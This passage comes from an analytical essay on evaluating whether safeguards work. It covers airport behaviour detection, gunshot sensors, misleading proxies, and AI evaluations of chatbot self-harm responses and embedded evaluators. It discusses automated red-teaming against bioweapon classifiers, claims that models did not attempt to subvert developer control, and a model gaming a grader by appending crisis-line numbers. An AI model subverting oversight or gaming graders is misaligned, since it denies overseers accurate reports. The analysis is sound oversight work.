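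GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) concludes that these results cannot demonstrate that SPOT was effective. Its most damaging objection is that passengers in the SPOT group were more likely to meet a police officer, and so to be arrested. Passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour began the search with enough points to have been stopped, while those picked at random began with few or none, and both groups needed the same total before officers called the police. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for things like outstanding warrants, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct, whereas everyone arrested from the random group had fraudulent documents or an illegal or prohibited item. When arrests are excluded, SPOT was only slightly more likely than random selection to produce a hit.

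Bias could explain even that slight advantage. The officers knew how each passenger had been chosen and may have searched the random ones less thoroughly. Also, 61% of the random searches but only 33% of the SPOT referrals took place between July and September, when the mix of travellers may have been different.

Selection was not always random either. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. Some airports excluded groups that local officials thought it unreasonable to search. If those groups were lower-risk, as GAO suspected, leaving them out would have raised the hit rate among random passengers and made SPOT look worse than it was. The study's flaws do not all bias the results in the same direction, so it is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that SPOT failed. GAO records that the department itself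 had called the study an initial step that was not designed to validate the programme fully.

A better random sample would have fixed the comparison but not the outcome being measured. Even if one passenger in a million were planning an attack, which is surely an overestimate, a random sample of 71,589 would have a 93% chance of containing no attackers. A study of this size could therefore compare only how well the two methods found forged passports and drugs, not how well they found attackers.

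GAO also describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad, in which the choice of baseline changed the result. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected passengers to be referred for further questioning, but the two groups also differed in their physical attributes. When the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar attributes, the difference in referrals disappeared. They attributed the original result largely to profiling.

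The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding until it had better evidence. It argued that SPOT was meant to pick out people showing simple emotions such as fear or stress for closer screening, not to identify terrorists specifically. By that standard, stopping any nervous passenger counts as a success. Under the programme's own strategic plan, however, behaviour detection had to be dedicated to "finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

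### Gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a bang came from, an employee of the vendor listens to the recording, and the vendor alerts the police if it sounds like a gunshot. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for the system in 2018.

The company behind ShotSpotter says the system is 97% accurate, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Questions Raised About Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection*. A buyer would need to know how errors are found to interpret that figure. A police officer who arrives at an empty corner usually can't tell whether the noise was a firework or a gunshot that left no trace. If an alert counts as correct unless the police report a mistake, most of these doubtful cases will count as correct. An error rate based on complaints also tends to miss gunshots that the microphones didn't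 detect, because nobody knows to complain about them.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counts what police recorded after gunshot alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts and reported a probable gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. (The audit is unclear about which total its 9.1% refers to, and WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* applies it to the wrong one.) The audit could link only 1,056 alerts to a documented stop of a suspect, and police recovered a gun in 152 of those cases.

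SoundThinking, the vendor, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the audit wrongly implies many false alerts. The objection is reasonable, because a shooter may be gone within a minute and a revolver leaves no cartridge cases behind. The 97% is about noises and the 9.1% is about what police found afterwards, so both could be right. But the company also argues that an alert is itself evidence that someone fired a gun. That can't settle how often alerts are wrong, because every false alert would also count as evidence of gunfire.

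The audit has no baseline either. It does not compare alerts with emergency calls from residents who heard shots. Those calls may lead to evidence more or less often than one time in ten. It also cannot show how many of the 4,556 reports police would have filed anyway because somebody phoned. Research in Washington, DC, suggests that police would have missed many of these incidents, since residents called about only 12.4% of shootings. But that research used ShotSpotter to count the shootings, so the true share would be higher if many of the alerts were false.

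The Chicago Office of Inspector General also summarises two studies that looked for an effect on crime. In St Louis, Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn (2020) found that emergency calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors went in, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%. They found no significant reduction in crime attributable to the sensors. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found no significant effect of gunshot sensors on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences.

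A local effect may not show up in county totals. If sensors covered the neighbourhoods with a third of a county's gun homicides and prevented a tenth of those, the county's total would fall by only about 3%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Still, the two studies used different methods, and neither found the reduction a city would presumably hope for.

Gunshot detectors could be worth having even if they prevent no shootings. Police might reach wounded people sooner and get them to hospital in time. They might also go to more scenes, collect more cartridge cases and solve more crimes. A study of response times would have to start the clock at the gunshot, because dispatch records leave out the time saved when an alert arrives before any phone call. It would also have to check whether thousands of extra trips delayed the response to other emergencies. A study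 of evidence would have to count only the evidence police would have missed without the sensors. Good results in either study would be little evidence of whether there were fewer shootings.

### Choosing the outcome before the results

If St Louis had decided, after seeing the figures, to judge its sensors by emergency calls, it could have announced a 30% fall in reports of gunfire. But residents may have stopped phoning because they assumed the microphones had already alerted the police. The 80% rise in police responses could likewise have been used by critics as a sign that the sensors wasted officers' time or by supporters as proof that they worked. Evaluators can avoid this by stating, before anyone has seen the results, which measure counts and whether a rise or a fall would count as success.

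Chance makes the problem worse. If cameras had no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a significant result by luck, the chance of at least one such result among 13 systems would be 49%. Splitting each system's figures into ten types of crime would give 130 comparisons, of which six or seven would probably be significant. A sponsor looking for a success to publicise, or a critic looking for a failure, could nearly always find one among them.

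At Northern Estate, one of the residential systems in the Home Office evaluation, total crime fell only from 112 offences to 101, and the difference from its control area was not significant. But burglary fell by 47% while it doubled in the control area. Reducing burglary was already one of the system's main objectives, so this result is stronger evidence than it would be if Gill and Spriggs had simply picked the offence with the most impressive figures. The numbers are still too small to be sure of the result.

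## Why do sponsors leave success undefined, and what makes them define it?

The planners of the Northern Estate cameras made reducing burglary a main objective, but few sponsors say in advance what would count as success. This is partly carelessness, but sponsors also have reasons for leaving success undefined, and not all of those reasons are selfish.

### What a sponsor risks by naming a target

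Suppose a company believes, correctly, that its filter cuts the number of people its users defraud by 20%. If an evaluation of the filter has a standard error of 10 percentage points, it has about a two-thirds chance of giving an answer between 10% and 30%. A company that promised a cut of at least 20% would therefore miss its target half the time, even though it was right about the filter. To have a 95% chance of success, it could promise a cut of only 3% or 4%, which would look unimpressive in a press release. The company can avoid the risk of missing a target by promising "robust safeguards" instead, because no evaluation result would contradict that promise.

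Better measurement would help an honest company, because four times as much data would halve the standard error and let the company promise nearly 12% with the same chance of success. But the extra data would cost money and make a failure harder to explain away, so a company that privately doubts its filter has good reason not to collect it.

A mitigation can also be useful to its sponsor without reducing harm. If a victim sues, the company will want to show that it had a usage policy, scanned for violations and closed accounts. Output measures are enough for that, and an internal estimate that the bans prevented almost nothing would hurt its defense. Outside assessment could serve the same purpose. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

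Sponsors can neglect effectiveness without any such calculation. *Effectiveness fettered by bureaucracy* applies the political scientist James Q. Wilson's work on public agencies to intelligence surveillance. It attributes the neglect to the difficulty of evaluating effectiveness, compared with spending or legal compliance, and to the unobservable outcomes of intelligence work. An auditor can check invoices and warrants, but no document records an attack that never happened. An AI company is in a similar position because it knows how many accounts it banned but not whom the banned users might have defrauded.

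### Respectable reasons for vagueness

Publishing a threshold can help attackers. A fraudster who learned that a company closes accounts after five flagged conversations could stop at four. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for redacting parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Its board and all its full-time employees can read the complete version. The risk is a good reason to hide how a filter works, but not to hide what the filter is meant to achieve, because a fraudster gains nothing from knowing that the company hopes to cut the number of victims by a fifth.

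An early target can also fix attention on the wrong measure. A company that promised to halve the number of flagged conversations could quickly do so by making the classifier less sensitive. Even a target set in good faith may turn out to be useless. As part of its goal of upholding Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document. It found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. If the goal had been to check a fixed share of the data every month, staff might still be running those checks.

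In October 2026 Anthropic retired that whole goal while it considers which goals would work better. The freedom to do this is valuable, but it could also let a company drop a goal it was about to miss. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening goals merely because it can't meet them, and it keeps an archive of the old ones, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

Secrecy is the hardest reason for an outsider to assess. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a believable commercial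 reason, and METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might disagree.

### A complaint to the Pentagon

TRAILBLAZER was an NSA programme to build new tools for analysing digital communications. Some NSA staff preferred THINTHREAD, a smaller system they had developed. Three of them, Ed Loomis, Bill Binney and Kirk Wiebe, retired in October 2001, alarmed that the agency was turning their technology on Americans. According to the Cato Institute, they tried and failed to get a hearing from the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. In September 2002 they and Diane Roark, a former congressional aide, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste, fraud and abuse in TRAILBLAZER.

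The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) appeared 27 months later. According to its covering memo, the audit "was initiated from a Hotline complaint", so it was not a routine review. NSA management rejected at least one of its recommendations. The audit supported the allegations of waste, according to *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*, by the watchdog group POGO. The public could not read any of the audit until POGO obtained a copy in 2011.

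By then the Justice Department had prosecuted Thomas Drake, an NSA manager who had helped the auditors. POGO reports that most of the Espionage Act charges against him concerned documents connected to that help. The government dropped those charges, but other officials considering helping an auditor would have noticed the case.

Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to get a programme evaluated. They depend on someone who understands the programme, thinks it is failing and will take a personal risk to say so. The complaint also shapes what the inquiry examines, so an allegation of waste leads to an audit of requirements and spending. An efficient programme that prevented nothing might never attract a complaint.

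### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European Union tried writing the evaluation into the law instead. Regulation 2021/1232 temporarily exempted messaging and email services from some privacy rules so they could voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and grooming of children. In return, companies had to publish yearly figures that included how many cases they found and how often they made mistakes. National governments had to supply statistics on reports, victims and convictions. The European Commission then had to assess, among other things, whether the scanning was proportionate.

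The Commission's first report, in December 2023, concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer. Companies had counted different things, and many governments had sent incomplete figures. If one company counts accounts and another counts images, their totals can't be added together. The Commission still found no indication that the exemption was disproportionate, but this is weak support for the law because data this incomplete could hardly have shown otherwise.

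In 2024 the EU extended the exemption until 3 April 2026, and the Commission later gave companies a standard form for their figures. If the form had existed in 2021, the first report could have compared companies' figures directly. But even a perfect form would have left out H0, the harm that would have occurred without the scanning. A count of children identified through company reports includes some the police would have found anyway, and it doesn't account for any abusers who moved to services that don't scan.

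Still, the reporting duty was better than none, because the law named the figures in advance and everyone could see that they were missing. The NSA's critics needed a complaint and a long wait to learn as much about TRAILBLAZER.

### A target that Anthropic set in advance

AI companies sometimes define success beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 its internal red-teaming would produce findings more substantial, taken together, than those outsiders submitted to its bug bounties.

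In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties it ran between April and September against the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The comparison covered the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

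Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 results are not independent, since an attack that defeats one classifier may also defeat another. But even if we count only the eight questions, a machine equally matched with its opponent would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. The best human submission is also a much more demanding baseline than the average one.

A better reason for caution is that bounty hunters may stop once they have enough to claim the prize, so their best submission may not be the best they could have done. Another is that Anthropic judged the contest itself, and the criterion "more substantial" leaves room for judgement. Anthropic plans to publish more detail, which should let outsiders check how it scored the two sides.

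The result is good evidence that the company can now find flaws faster, but much weaker evidence about harm. Finding a flaw raises the filter's recall only if somebody fixes it, and the fix reduces harm only if real attackers would have used that flaw and had no good substitute for the model. The result could also be bad news, because if an automated system can match weeks of human effort in a day or two, an attacker might build a similar one, although Anthropic's system may have had advantages that an outsider would lack.

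Anthropic was probably able to define success for this goal because it could set both methods the same task and didn't need to know anything about victims. Its other goals are looser. One, due on the same date, is a system that conducts "effective investigations" of attacks with little or no human involvement, but the public roadmap doesn't define "effective". Anthropic also commits in the roadmap to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as today's, while warning that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. That warning is fair because attackers adapt, but it doesn't prevent Anthropic from reporting how effective the protections were over the past six months.

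### Should evaluators test claims or look for evidence?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms. Anthropic had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" by mid-October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with four organisations.

What these evaluators should do once inside is in dispute. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they verify or falsify the developers' own safety claims. It is now trying this at OpenAI, with a team of six working there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that the team will assess:

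- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- Any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Cotra thinks companies' current claims are too imprecise to verify, and she wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first. She thinks publishing that evidence would have benefits that a verdict on a claim would not. Companies could learn from one another's methods, which they struggle to share privately. Scientists with no stake in going faster could join the debate. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

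An earlier review illustrates her worry. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and METR (2025) reviewed the argument. A reviewer can find gaps in such an argument, but it is hard to say what observation would prove "very low" false. It is easier to say what would disprove Apollo's claims. For example, a single confirmed attempt at subversion inside OpenAI would refute the third.

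Confirming that claim is much harder than refuting it. If evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 300 attempts in a million sessions. They would also have to be sure they could recognise an attempt. Testing is therefore better for catching a company's false claims than for reassuring outsiders that its claims are true. It also misses anything nobody has made a claim about, and Cotra points out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

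The two approaches are more compatible than the argument suggests. Investigators looking for evidence need hypotheses, and a company's claims are an obvious source. Once there is enough evidence to show which claims are realistic, a company can reasonably commit to one. Claims about fraud and spam could probably reach that stage sooner. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on its models during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to show whether refusals and bans protect the public.

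### Access, findings and decisions

Employee-like access does not solve the problem named in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. If nobody at a company has tried to find out what would have happened without a filter, an evaluator can read every document there and learn nothing about it. Reviewers of American phone surveillance had excellent access but still disagreed.

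The terms of access matter too. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles give it time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The terms Mowshowitz quotes allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

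Many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but is glad the pilot exists and approves of the organisations chosen for it. Both reactions are reasonable. Apollo's right to explain what it could not examine is especially useful because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

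Evaluation findings also need to lead to action. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the company made no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard or model change that it attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the study could track, and only one case involved binding action.

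The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a company that fixes a flaw without crediting the evaluator counts as not responding. The other 14% may overstate the evaluators' influence, since some of those companies might have found and fixed the same problems themselves. The study therefore can't measure the effect of outside evaluation, which would require an estimate of what companies would have fixed without it. It does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning led to anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the research institute GovAI, recommends that evaluators report at least quarterly and list the recommendations a company has not yet addressed, which would take little effort.

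### What the rules require

Companies also face legal and political pressure to show that their safeguards work. The main instruments differ in how much they ask for.

| Instrument | Main duties | Who sets the thresholds | Does it demand measured results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise risk assessments and report serious incidents | The company | Only a summary of whatever the company assessed |
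| EU Code of Practice | Set measurable risk tiers, then test models and their mitigations | The company, under the eye of the EU's AI Office | Yes, mostly of capabilities and performance |
| White House Accord | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 | Not yet settled | Not so far |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess the effectiveness of their mitigations for catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't define effectiveness or set a minimum for it, but it allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The fines give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to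 make them vague, since a precise promise is easier to break.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new legislation increasingly treats safety frameworks as a way to hold AI companies to account, although the companies wrote the frameworks themselves. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that even the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A regulator can enforce such a framework and learn only that the company followed its own procedures.

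The EU Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most demanding of the three. Its risk tiers have to be measurable, and companies should test whether the mitigations they rely on work as planned and how easily people can get around them. These tests measure performance rather than effectiveness, and the Code doesn't cover most ordinary fraud because it focuses on large-scale risks.

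The White House Accord is voluntary, and its deadlines apply to procedures. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The January standards could still require results, but a list of mandatory controls would be much easier to agree on. To make effectiveness auditable, the standards would have to require each company to name an outcome, a baseline and a minimum reduction for at least some of its mitigations before the auditor starts work.

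Governments may not need new laws to ask for this. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already provides the mandate and authority to evaluate AI more rigorously. Procurement looks especially promising for ordinary misuse. A department that buys a chatbot can tie part of the payment to measured results, so a company that wants the contract has to agree in advance on what those results would be.

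## Which outcome should be measured?

A government department that ties payment for a chatbot to measured results has to decide which results to measure. If it wants to protect people from scams, it could measure how much money victims lose, how many scams criminals carry out, how much the chatbot helps them, or how often the chatbot refuses to help in a test. Victims' losses measure the harm directly, while the test score is the least direct measure but much quicker and cheaper to collect.

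| Measure | Example for scams | Who can observe it | How soon | What could change it without changing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Share of scam prompts the model refuses | Anyone with access to the model | Hours | The developer trains the model on similar prompts |
| Behaviour in real use | Share of real scam requests the model answers | The company and anyone it lets in | Days or weeks | Scammers disguise their requests, so the company recognises fewer |
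| Completed harmful act | Scam messages users send with the model's help | Recipients, phone companies and sometimes the police | Weeks or months | Scammers send more messages to people who ignore them |
| Injury or loss | Money victims lose | Victims, banks and courts | Months or years | Only the record can change, for example if banks make reporting easier |

The closer an outcome is to actual harm, the harder it is to trace a change in it to the mitigation. For example, if scam losses fall after an AI company adds a filter to its chatbot, the cause might be that banks started delaying suspicious payments. To tell whether the filter helped, someone would have to connect the company's conversation records with the banks' payment records, and neither side can see the other's.

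Measuring self-harm has the same problem. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In a case like hers, usually nobody links the company's record of the warning signs to the authorities' record of the death.

Evaluators often use a proxy, and for some harms they have no choice. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* points out that nobody tests for biological risks by carrying out a biological attack.

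### The heart drugs that improved the proxy

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die than those without. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to keep taking it or to take a placebo.

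Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the proxy in all of these patients, but they more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could trigger fatal rhythms in a damaged heart.

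Without the placebo group, the doctors might never have noticed the harm. They would have seen a patient's heartbeat become more regular and, if the patient later died, blamed the heart disease.

### The test a proxy must pass

Let P0 be the level of the proxy without the mitigation and P1 its level with the mitigation. Let b be the harm prevented by each unit of reduction in the proxy, and c the harm that the mitigation adds in any other way. The effect is then

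D = b(P0 − P1) − c.

The doctors knew that irregular beats and deaths were correlated, but the correlation doesn't show that b is above zero. Scarring of the heart might cause both, in which case suppressing the beats would prevent nothing. Even if b is positive, c can outweigh it. The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If suppressing irregular beats prevented 10 deaths per 1,000, the drugs must have caused 58 in other ways, and measuring the beats would not have revealed those deaths.

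The changes a mitigation causes in a good proxy must predict the changes it causes in the outcome, which is a stricter test than correlation. An evaluator can check this by collecting several controlled comparisons that measured both and seeing whether larger improvements in the proxy went with larger reductions in harm. One comparison isn't enough to establish a proxy, though it can be enough to discredit one.

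A proxy that works for one kind of mitigation can fail for another, because c depends on the mitigation. A proxy can also understate a mitigation's benefit. Beta blockers, another type of heart drug, suppress irregular beats only modestly but reduce deaths after a heart attack.

A chatbot update might halve the number of bad replies to suicidal users by making the model end those conversations early. If the longer conversations had been leading some people to call a friend or a doctor, the update could increase injuries even though the proxy, the number of bad replies, improved.

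### When a score becomes a target

Even a proxy that passes can stop working once people optimize for it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed this in 1975 in statistics that governments were using to control the money supply. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the equation, b shrinks because people look for the easiest way to move the proxy, which may not affect harm at all.

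If a grader gives a chatbot credit for mentioning a crisis line, training might produce a model that adds the phone number to every reply and otherwise answers as before. In their review of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues warn that relying on fixed metrics encourages this kind of gaming.

A test can also mislead when nobody is gaming it, because it may not measure the concept it is supposed to measure, such as safety. The extent to which it does is called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found common problems in their tasks and scoring that undermine the claims people base on them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. A model may find errors that a tester inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but that is not direct evidence that it could help someone work out why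 their own experiment failed.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The guidance says a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. That is the right concept, but in practice graders judge whether the model did the right thing when given a particular input. To do this, they must assume what the user would have done next, and somebody has to check that assumption against what users really do.

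Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels they use. On a pass-or-fail test, a model's score would improve if a mitigation fixed nine trivial failures but introduced one that could kill somebody.

### Counting harm per user

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and 100 harmful incidents in one year, then 30 million users and 150 incidents the next. Total harm has risen by half, but incidents per million users have fallen from 10 to 5. A hospital that has to treat the injured needs to know the total. The rate is usually a better guide to whether the product has become safer, because it allows for exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred.

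The number of incidents per user can also mislead. If the original 10 million users still had 100 incidents and 20 million lower-risk newcomers had 50, the rate would halve although nobody was any safer. A better denominator would include only use in which the harm could realistically occur, such as conversations about suicide in a study of self-harm.

Under-reporting can also distort the rate. The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure, the true rate of harm and the share of incidents that people report. If people reported 20% of incidents in the first year and 10% in the second, the true totals would be 500 and 1,500, and the true rate would be 50 per million users in both years. The apparent improvement would come entirely from the drop in reporting. If the reported share had stayed at 20%, both recorded totals would still be too low, but the percentage change in the rate would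 be correct.

### A case study of chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to separate these factors. An analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, from direct measurements if possible, otherwise from proxies or experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The result falls into one of four categories:

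- **Escalating:** harm per unit of exposure is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per unit of exposure is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per unit of exposure is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per unit of exposure is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

If the trends are too uncertain, the result is unclassifiable.

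Their case study covers conversations in which American users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a response as bad if the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with bad responses. The share with bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, and the framework classifies the trend as "mitigating", with a probability of 59%.

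The case study is a useful demonstration of the method, but the "harm" it measures is a chatbot's behaviour rather than an injury. The estimated improvement also comes almost entirely from one set of test scores. The researchers assumed from OpenAI's figures that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, and applied these shares to every chatbot. OpenAI chose its test conversations to provoke bad responses and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high.

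Annual totals also hide what happened within 2025. Under the study's assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. The 2025 average was about 77,000 a week. Comparing the annual totals would suggest that total harm was rising when it had probably just fallen steeply. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a reversal within a period.

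The researchers also warn that public incident databases, which mostly collect news stories, include only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent dramatic events reported in English. After removing duplicates and general stories from one database, they found one individual case of self-harm or suicide in 2024 and three in 2025. These counts can't be used to estimate the true number, because most conversations about suicide are private and families may not know that a chatbot was involved. The researchers recommend measuring harms like this with surveys and data from the companies.

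Deliberate harm is even harder to classify, because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks often go unreported. Under the framework, both deepfake scams and cyberattacks were unclassifiable.

### What OpenAI measured

The company figures in the case study come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to update GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and announced that responses falling short of its desired behaviour dropped by 65% to 80%. It measured the change in three ways.

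| Area | Weekly users showing possible signs | Fall in undesired responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Compliant responses on an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

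The percentages are small, but they represent many people. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share hasn't changed, at least 1.5 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

All three methods showed an improvement, so the model's behaviour probably did get better. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the results for real use are percentage reductions without the underlying rates. In a million conversations, a 65% fall would mean 65,000 fewer undesired responses if the rate started at 10%, but only 650 fewer if it started at 0.1%. The results also depend on which conversations OpenAI's systems detected.

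Goodhart's law is another concern because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to desired behaviour to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, and they show smaller improvements than the automated tests, on which undesired responses fell by 61% to 94%. But the clinicians compared the update with a different model, so training for the test may not explain the gap. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts can differ over what a good response is.

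These results don't show that fewer people were injured, because OpenAI scored the model's words and didn't report what happened to users afterwards. A response that failed to "fully comply" might have been dangerous or only slightly clumsy, and a fall in clumsy responses would prevent few injuries. There was also little time to observe any effect on injuries. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, only 24 days before the company published its results. To estimate that effect, OpenAI would have to compare people who had the update with similar people who didn't, either by following up consenting users or by working with health researchers who could link chatbot use to medical records.

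Later data from outside the company also concern behaviour. In August 2026 Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model versions from several developers, using more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, though some still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death.

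Transluce's evaluation is good evidence that OpenAI's improvement was real and that other developers made similar progress. Simulated users allow a fair comparison because every model can be tested with the same ones, but they can't be injured, so the evaluation can't show how many injuries the better responses prevented. Transluce also had to test the older models through the API, where they may have behaved differently from the versions most people used.

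The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, another outside test, found a failure in a different safeguard, the alerts sent to parents. It reported in October 2026 that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no parent account received an alert. If each alert had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of all 12 failing in 12 cases would be about 1 in 4,000. A single flaw affecting all new accounts could explain the failures, so the result may not apply to accounts that teenagers have used for months. But it shows why a company should measure whether alerts arrive as well as how the model replies.

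*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be much more informative if it included absolute rates of undesired responses and the results of following up even a small sample of users, rather than another percentage reduction.

### Attempts and completed harms

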